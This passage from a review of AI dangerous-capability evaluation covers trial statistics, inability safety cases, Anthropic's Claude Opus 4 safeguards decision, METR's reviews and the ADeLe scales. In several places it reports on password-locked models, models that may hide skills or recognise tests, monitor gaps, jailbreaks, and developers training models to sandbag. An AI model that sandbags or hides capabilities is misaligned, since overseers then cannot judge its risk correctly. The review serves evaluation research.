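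To find out whether a team succeeds 90% of the time, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability, such as a password-locked model. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

### Tests of many capabilities, and tasks with many steps

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the problem as a statistical test of whether a model's success rate is below a preset threshold. They find that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support the policy claims made for them. For example, 50 trials can never show that a success rate is below 1% at the usual 5% significance level, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 50 about 60% of the time.

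Testers usually examine several capabilities at once, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model has a 1% success rate on each of ten dangerous tasks, and testers try each task 299 times. Each task has about a 5% chance of a clean result, but the chance that at least one of the ten comes out clean is about 40%. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each task then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a version of the Simes correction, which is usually less strict.

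Testers can reduce the number of trials by testing sequentially, which means updating the likelihood ratio after every trial and stopping when it crosses one of two limits set beforehand. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Testers who stop when the results look good do not get the same guarantee on error rates.

Long tasks are hard to test because models so rarely complete them. Testers can instead divide a task into milestones and start the model at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 test of this kind, in which each of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed ten times at every one of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts at individual milestones a model could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

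| What happens after a failure | Attempts the record supports |
|---|---|
| The model returns to the start | 169 by a formula, 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| The model keeps the milestones it has passed | 10 |

The answers differ so much because they depend on whether a model keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose every milestone has the same success rate. If that rate were 8.8%, 40 failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5%. A model that has to start again after a failure needs four successes in a row, and at the same rate the probability of that is about six in 100,000. A model that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, across any of its attempts. An attacker can keep that progress by saving a copy of the work after each milestone, so the cautious reading is that the 40 failures support only ten attempts.

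Even that figure depends on three assumptions that the test didn't check: the model doesn't improve by learning from its failures, it has no other route to the goal, and the prepared starting points are at least as favourable as the situations it would reach by itself.

### What more trials cannot fix

All these limits apply only to further attempts of the same kind. Thousands more runs of GPT-4 Turbo on Meta's hacking exercises would have given a more precise estimate of its low score with Meta's prompt, but would not have shown that it could get full marks with better tools.

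The choice of prompts matters too, because if a model fails only on requests a benchmark leaves out, running more of the benchmark's prompts will not reveal the failure. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 requests from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Most of those users were not attackers, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent attacks.

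*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that finite tests can sometimes certify how well a model performs across several random environments. It also proves that they cannot in general certify that a rule holds for every possible input if testers see only the model's answers. For example, a password-locked model can fail every test that lacks the password and still have the skill.

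Barnett and Thiergart extend the point to everything an attacker might change, such as the training or the scaffold, so they deny that failures can set an upper bound on capability. They add that a model may learn missing skills from its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task could look safe, yet reach the required level after reading the right material.

Testers may also choose the wrong tasks. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model can fail a proxy task and still be dangerous if there is another route to the harm. They think testers with enough expertise could rule out other routes for human attackers, but see no clear way to do so for an AI system acting by itself, which might use methods no person would.

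This argument shows that failures cannot prove a model incapable under all conditions, but they can still be useful evidence. If a team's methods reliably bring out a skill in models known to have it, their failure on a new model should lower our estimate of the risk. Barnett and Thiergart claim that a failure is not strong evidence on its own, which is consistent with an argument that combines it with evidence about the testers' methods and the likely attackers.

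### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out such an argument. A safety case is a structured explanation of why a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting, and industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them. An inability argument is one kind, which claims that a model is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards. It has these steps:

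1. A red team, whose job is to think and act like attackers, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm.
2. The team designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do for any of those ways to work.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant skills.
5. The model will still be unable to do the tasks after any learning or modification while it is in use.
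6. The red team is good enough, compared with real attackers, at finding ways to cause harm.

Clymer and colleagues treat failure after fine-tuning on demonstrations as strong evidence that a model lacks a skill, at least for the methods demonstrated. They give less weight to failure after reinforcement learning, which fits the results with password-locked models. They acknowledge that nobody has a good understanding of when fine-tuning on demonstrations works.

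Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the argument for cyberattacks. They start with the easiest harmful uses, reasoning that a model too weak for those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their main example, a technical person with no hacking expertise wants to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Each stage also comes with "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail.

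| Stage | What the developer has to show | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | The list covers the attacks that matter | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| Choosing proxy tasks | Scores on hacking exercises predict real ability, and the pass mark matches what an apprentice can do | Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model fails |
| Running the tests | The testers got enough out of the model for the attacker in question | Other people may keep better methods private, and states may have better training data |

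The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for a novice, but for a sophisticated group, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. They leave new kinds of cyberattack out of the tests because nobody can list them, and propose monitoring for them after release. AISI, which helped write the template, calls it a proof of concept.

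Companies have often published much less than this. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman complains that they usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, show that a model is safe.

Both groups recommend a safety margin to allow for missed skills and later improvements. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of a dangerous task, because a model that fails even those is further from danger than one that fails only the last step. But nobody has a reliable way to decide how large the margin should be, and GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.05 on Meta's exercises would have looked like a very wide one.

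### When can testers match an attacker?

The inability argument has to bound only what the relevant people could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do. Redwood Research therefore asks whether the red team is more capable than the attackers it stands in for. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the terrorists likely to act alone. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle, so they disagree with the inability argument's supporters mainly about how often anyone can meet the condition.

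Testers who only match the attackers' skill and effort can easily miss an attack that the attackers later find. Suppose both sides make the same number of independent attempts, and each has a 50% chance of at least one success. The chance that the testers find nothing and the attackers succeed is then 25%. To make that outcome unlikely, the testers need many more attempts than the attackers, or better methods.

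When a company keeps a model on its own servers, its testers can use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, fine-tune it on dangerous tasks and spend far more than a lone attacker could. Outsiders will still invent better prompts and scaffolds, but the company can repeat its tests with those that become public and restrict the model if the results get worse. Redwood Research thinks a red team can stay ahead of lone attackers this way, provided the model's weights stay secure. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and retrain it.

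The condition is much harder to meet against a government. A state may have expert staff and a private collection of software flaws to train a model on, and testers can't easily find out how capable the state is. It might also steal the weights, which would remove many of the testers' advantages. Barnett and Thiergart note that such an attacker may have little use for a model weaker than its own experts. This no longer applies if the model exceeds human ability or makes attacks cheap enough to run on a much larger scale.

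Publishing the weights gives everyone the same access. OpenAI tried to allow for this before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises. The resulting versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below "High", the capability level it was testing for. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) concludes that the larger model did not reach High in either field, even with OpenAI's own advanced training methods.

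OpenAI's result is much better evidence than a low score on the original model, because few attackers at the time could have matched OpenAI's training. But OpenAI could not recall the weights after releasing them, so attackers can keep applying newer methods and better training data to them. Redwood Research doubts that any team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. The result therefore supports a stronger claim about what attackers could do with 2025 methods than about what they could do in later years.

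OpenAI also argued that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of OpenAI's biology tests. This argument is about how much danger the release added, so it would apply even if both models were dangerous. If every developer relied on it, a series of small increases could add up to a large one.

A red team that outperforms human attackers also cannot establish what a model might do by itself. The model might use skills that no person had managed to bring out, or it might hide skills during the test. Barnett and Thiergart consider this a more basic problem than misuse because a better red team does not solve it.

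Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially very strong, but expect them to work poorly for more powerful models. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running. Its developer would instead have to argue that safeguards prevent harm, or that the system would not cause harm even if it could.

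## Claude Opus 4 and later releases: deciding when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards designed for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It did so because its evidence that Opus 4 couldn't do this was too weak, although it had not established that the model could. OpenAI later made similar decisions about two of its products. Many of the tests have since become too easy for the models, and companies now rely more on human trials, expert judgement and the strength of their safeguards.

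### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic released every Claude model before Opus 4 under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds defences against persistent attempts to get round those refusals and against theft of the model's weights by criminals. A model needs ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 covers models that could help state weapons programmes.

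The policy also covers uncertain cases. Anthropic explained when it announced the release that a model needs the higher level of protection unless the company has determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. The company therefore does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before protecting it.

In the system card, the document published with the model, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a failure is evidence that the model is below the danger threshold. A rule-in test is harder, and consistent success on it is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because ruling danger in usually requires a trial with people. A model that passes a rule-out test may still be harmless, but the developer can't use that test as evidence that it is.

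### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 showed

Anthropic tested Opus 4 alongside Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it released at the same time. These are the main results on biology:

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write a plan for acquiring a weapon, with or without the model | Acceptable if the model multiplies the score by 2.8 or less; significant extra risk at 5 or more | 2.53 | 1.70 |
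| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA orders that would get past suppliers' safety checks | A complete, workable design for one pathogen | None | None |
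| LAB-Bench, questions about laboratory work | Human level on all four parts | Three parts | Close on three parts |

The planning trial came closest to measuring how much the model helped people. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write their plans. The control group used only the internet, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% in the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, but every participant made critical mistakes.

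Opus 4's factor of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. The small size of the groups supports that judgement. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points for both averages. If this is the spread among about nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the factor runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, well above the limit.

The upper threshold, a factor of 5, is harder to defend because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman calls the thresholds for this trial and for the weapons questions absurd. The weapons questions compared the model with specialists who had doctorates, but a novice could become dangerous long before matching them on 80% of the questions.

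There was clearer evidence of risk from the virology tasks, which tested whether an agent could work through the stages of obtaining a dangerous virus. On one task, Opus 4 scored above the threshold for ruling in a dangerous capability. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters and how much of the help measured in a test would carry over to the real world.

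Some of the scores also depended on elicitation. Anthropic gave the models specialised tools, revised its prompts after studying failures and, where it could, used versions trained not to refuse. But on the first virology task the ordinary versions scored higher than the versions trained not to refuse, so removing refusals did not bring out the best performance. On a separate set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but reached 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right.

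Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, although the evidence was not much clearer than it was for Opus 4. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Its factor of 1.70 came from an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic relied on the wider pattern of evidence. Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly on its predecessor, and Deloitte's staff did not think the improvement was enough to increase harm. Stein-Perlman replies that being weaker than Opus 4 doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities.

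### Acting as if the model can

"We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said of Opus 4 in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A simple calculation shows why a company might accept the cost of safeguards anyway. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the capability, *H* the expected harm from releasing a capable model without extra safeguards, *r* the share of that harm that the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

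*q* × *r* × *H* > *C*

If *H* is 1,000 times *C* and the safeguards prevent half the harm, they are worthwhile whenever *q* is above 0.2%. Few test results could push the probability that low, so when the possible harm is enormous and the safeguards impose little burden, the exact scores hardly affect the decision.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company resolved to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and to start fixing problems with the protections. The decision to protect Opus 4 therefore does not seem to have depended on its test scores. The scores mattered more for Sonnet 4, which was released without the stronger protections.

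The main protection is a set of classifiers, language models that check prompts and replies in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. The company also searches past conversations for misuse and pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past the safeguards. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which gives staff more time to notice a theft.

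These measures use extra computing power and block some legitimate questions. Anthropic expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but a year later, when it launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions to the model. Vetted organisations can get exemptions, which helps an established laboratory more than a student or an independent researcher.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the safeguards from Opus 4 if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. With Fable 5, however, the company found that the danger was real. Adding safeguards as a precaution gives a developer time to find out whether a model is dangerous. It can also make finding out less urgent, because a company that already has safeguards in place gains little from learning exactly how dangerous the model is.

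OpenAI's equivalent of the ASL-3 threshold in biology is a rating of "High", for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI described its models in the first half of 2025 as "on the cusp" of this level. That July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it made a similar decision in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

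False alarms are a bigger problem in cybersecurity, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A filter that stops a stranger from looking for flaws in a program may also stop the program's owner from finding and fixing them.

### Tests that every new model passes

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it can no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic already considered the Virology Capabilities Test saturated in May 2025, because Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average. SecureBio, which wrote the unusual biology questions, expected human experts to score about 10% on them, and Sonnet 3.7 had scored 41%. OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially beat experts on three biology tests, and OpenAI noted that a fourth was reaching saturation.

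Companies can be inconsistent about what they conclude from a test. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic had called its LAB-Bench test saturated for Sonnet 3.7 and no longer valid for ruling out danger, but didn't repeat this when it reported Claude 4's results on the same test.

One response is to write harder tests. In a later system card, Anthropic kept the virology tasks and several of the question sets but added a virology trial with people, aimed at the ASL-4 threshold. It also reported expert questioning at that level, including some with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trials with people are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven developers in July 2025 and found a human trial only in Anthropic's reports. A trial of written plans also does not establish what people could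 do in practice, as the laboratory study with 153 participants showed.

According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and when a new model is significantly more capable, the company must discuss how that model affects the latest report.

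This lets Anthropic use evidence that no single test provides, but it makes the conclusion harder for outsiders to check. They can easily dispute a score of 83% against a bar of 80%, but with a long report they have to work out which of many judgements the conclusion depends on.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long, in August 2026. According to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of Anthropic's four risk ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low". Anthropic kept its "low" rating for the risk from AI systems that automate AI research, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. It also disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

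That gap matters because a company that no longer claims its model is harmless depends on its safeguards instead. Evidence about safeguards has the same weakness as evidence about capabilities. Testers who find no universal jailbreak may not have tried the right attack, and a monitor may raise no alarm because part of it is switched off.

Knowledge tests can't resolve this uncertainty, because two models with the same score could pose quite different risks to the public. *FUSE* examined 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted persistent questioning, and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and those that resisted well did not give less usable answers once they complied. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every family of models, while resistance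 followed no common trend.

### How much companies disclose about elicitation

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute used the standard in the EU's code of practice for AI companies to compare what eight developers had published about their elicitation methods.

| Developer and model | Elicitation methods reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More computation, repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, prompts revised after failures, versions without refusals |
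| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, including 12 at each hacking exercise; tools; further training, scaffolds and prompting, without specifying the tests they were for |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools, prompting, 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests |
| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok-4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

Five of the eight therefore gave readers no way to tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. The other three listed methods, but a list doesn't show how much each method raised the score or whether more effort would have raised it further. Results on password-locked models would be more informative.

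Stein-Perlman wrote in 2025 that companies had left several conclusions unexplained. OpenAI had not explained why o3 fell short of High in biology despite matching or beating experts. Google DeepMind had reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. OpenAI's Deep Research had solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, and OpenAI had judged it not dangerous without saying what score would have changed that judgment.

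He also criticises companies for allowing only one attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic once planned to allow ten, reasoning that a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved to succeed much more often.

A reader who replied to Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's high bars. The reader argued that models do better on short tests than in real work, because real work requires them to remember and learn over long periods, so a model with a dangerous-looking score may not be dangerous. This is plausible and consistent with the laboratory study. But it is a reason for Anthropic to explain the bars, which was Stein-Perlman's main request.

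METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. Anthropic planned changes in response, but METR took them into account in a second review and still found the support inadequate. METR doubted Anthropic's use of staff surveys because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. If surveys replace saturated tests, they will need to be checked too. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

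### Low risk because of limited capabilities

METR accepted a later "low" rating from Anthropic, with reservations. The rating, as of July 2026, covered the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

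On this view, the low rating still depends largely on the argument that the models are unable to cause serious harm, which will weaken as models improve. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. If so, the models may be closer to being able to cause serious harm than their test results suggest.

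METR reached a similar conclusion about automated research in November. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An early warning is of little use if experts can't agree, months later, whether it should have gone off.

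### What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

METR had much wider access to Anthropic's information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, carried out earlier that autumn before the model's release (METR, 2026).

| METR's work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could change |
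|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 assessment, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days of access to the model | It could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of the Risk Report | It could veto the review or remove any part, and removed nothing |
| Assessment of automated research, November | A private Risk Report and extensive unpublished data | It could remove confidential information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

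METR had the most information in November, when its readers were least able to check its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable aim, and METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence might not have settled much, since METR thought a lot of it had several plausible interpretations. Even so, the public has to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most.

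Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, set out a new arrangement that gives six METR staff access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture on more limited terms. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research.

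Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside a company because a model can cause harm while staff are using it internally, long before its release, so a test of the finished model comes too late. The danger also depends partly on whether the company's monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm, which no test of the model can measure.

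However, access doesn't guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure useful results now that the main companies have promised evaluators access. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. METR's November assessment suggests testing whether oversight is meaningful by checking if an evaluator can publish enough for someone else to disagree with its findings.

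Evaluators may also have reasons to be lenient towards the companies they test. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has independence rules whose check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators, who may not be invited back after a harsh report. METR's blunt reviews are some evidence that this pressure has not silenced it, but they cannot show what an evaluator with more to lose would leave out. A company could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed term, whatever the reports conclude.

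## ADeLe: predicting results on new tasks from what each task demands

Outside evaluators can check a company's test results, but they still have to work out what those results imply for untested tasks. An average score helps little with this. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. Using that score as a forecast would give the model about an 80% chance of solving each problem, even though some problems are much easier than others.

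An average score also doesn't show why a model failed. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, but one fails the 30 that need the most specialised knowledge and the other fails the 30 longest. Someone who wants to summarise long, simple documents should choose the first, but they couldn't tell that from the averages.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The method rates what each question demands, estimates what level of each demand a model can handle, and uses the ratings to predict which questions the model will get right. They tried it on 15 models, from OpenAI's early Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1.

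### From ratings to a prediction

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover knowledge of everyday life and of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences. The last two measure how long a competent person would take to answer a question and how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one.

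Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question one level higher. Each question also has a separate score for how hard its answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o rated each question on each scale. It received a description of the levels with three examples of each, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions, which came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the authors rated a sample of 50 questions per scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

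To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions on which no other scale had a higher rating. They calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

Here *d* is the question's demand, *k* is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and *a* is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 would therefore answer about half of level-4 questions correctly, not most of them.

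Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If testers repeated the level-5 questions hundreds of times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

Adding other models to the study would not change it either, which is an advantage over extracting hidden factors from many models' scores. The ADeLe Team points out that one such study found three factors and another found only one, largely because they used different models and benchmarks.

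The last step is to train a predictor for each model. Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest takes a question's 18 demand ratings and its guessing figure, and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. Once the questions have ratings, training takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

### One question worked through

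One of the 16,108 questions is a medical one about a 58-year-old man. The table shows the highest ratings GPT-4o gave it beside the abilities of an invented model. The other 13 ratings were 2 or lower.

| Scale | Question's demand | Invented model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine | 5 | 4.2 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 4.6 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 4.4 |
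| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.1 |
| Unusualness | 3 | 3.9 |

The model falls short only in applied science. If *k* is 1, the curve for that scale gives it a 1 / (1 + *e*^0.8), or 31%, chance of success. A model with an ability of 5.6 on that scale would have a 65% chance. If the model fails, the comparison suggests that it needs more medical knowledge rather than better reasoning.

This is a simplification, because the random forest uses all the ratings together. It can learn, for example, that a model often fails when a question is both long and unusual, even if the model can handle either demand alone.

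### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared their predictor with two others that used the wording of the questions. One was a random forest given a numerical summary of the words. The other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success, which took 300 GPU hours for each model assessed.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. So does the model's average, because it gives every question the same chance. These are the results across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

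| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The probabilities based on the ratings were also more realistic. On unfamiliar benchmarks, they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 and 12 for the other two predictors.

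Demand ratings had a much smaller advantage for o1, the strongest model. On unfamiliar benchmarks, predictions of o1's results had an AUROC of 0.710 with demand ratings and 0.704 with the fine-tuned Llama. For GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, the AUROC was 0.826 with demand ratings and 0.740 with the fine-tuned Llama. Zhou and colleagues found that predictions on new benchmarks were worse for reasoning models than for other models. They suggest this is because the test set had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Leading models are now far stronger than o1, so their results on those 16,108 questions would reveal even less about where they fail.

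The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and the ADeLe Team's figures for familiar and unfamiliar tasks are nearly the same as those in the 2025 version. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the journal paper, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC isn't the share of predictions that were correct.

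### What the ratings and scales leave out

GPT-4o answered only 71% of the questions correctly, so it rated the difficulty of thousands that it could not answer. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026) compares GPT-4o's ratings with those of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on questions about time. GPT-4o seems to have treated topics such as medieval history and German political parties as requiring everyday knowledge, although the scale's description excludes specialised academic knowledge.

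A consistent mistake of this kind may not make the predictions less accurate, because the random forest can learn that a high rating for "everyday knowledge" goes with a certain kind of failure. But the explanation would be wrong, and a developer who trusted it might try to improve the wrong skill. The human check only partly rules out such mistakes, because the raters helped write the paper and some questions were beyond their expertise.

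The authors also chose the scales, adapting them from research on human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and dropping abilities that text questions do not test, such as hearing. Six of the 18 scales predicted success about as well as the full set, so good predictions do not show that these 18 are the right ones. The ADeLe Team now says that the initial choice of scales matters little if researchers test how well the scales predict. So ADeLe is useful for forecasting, but it leaves open how many separate abilities a model has.

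Levels on different scales are also hard to compare. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had calibrated the rule of thumb that about a tenth as many people succeed at each higher level. The group, which includes several of ADeLe's creators, took questions from school and reasoning tests with known human results and used a language model to estimate how the whole world's population would do, allowing for age, schooling and other differences. On the recalibrated scales, AI models' knowledge ranked higher relative to people than their other abilities did. A model with a 4 in both knowledge and reasoning may therefore not compare equally well with people in each. However, the correction depends on a language model's estimates for people who never took the tests.

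ADeLe's most serious limit for judging danger is that it measures each model under one set-up. Zhou and colleagues gave the models no tools, limited most of them to 2,000 tokens per answer, and ran o1 at low reasoning effort. They reasonably describe ability as a property of the model that does not depend on the mix of questions, but ability still depends on elicitation, as GPT-4 Turbo's scores with and without Naptime showed. An attacker with a better scaffold could therefore get better results from a model than ADeLe predicts.

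Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could also exploit the published scales by training a strong model to fail questions above chosen levels. The model would then show a believable profile of weaknesses.

### Predicting what agents can do

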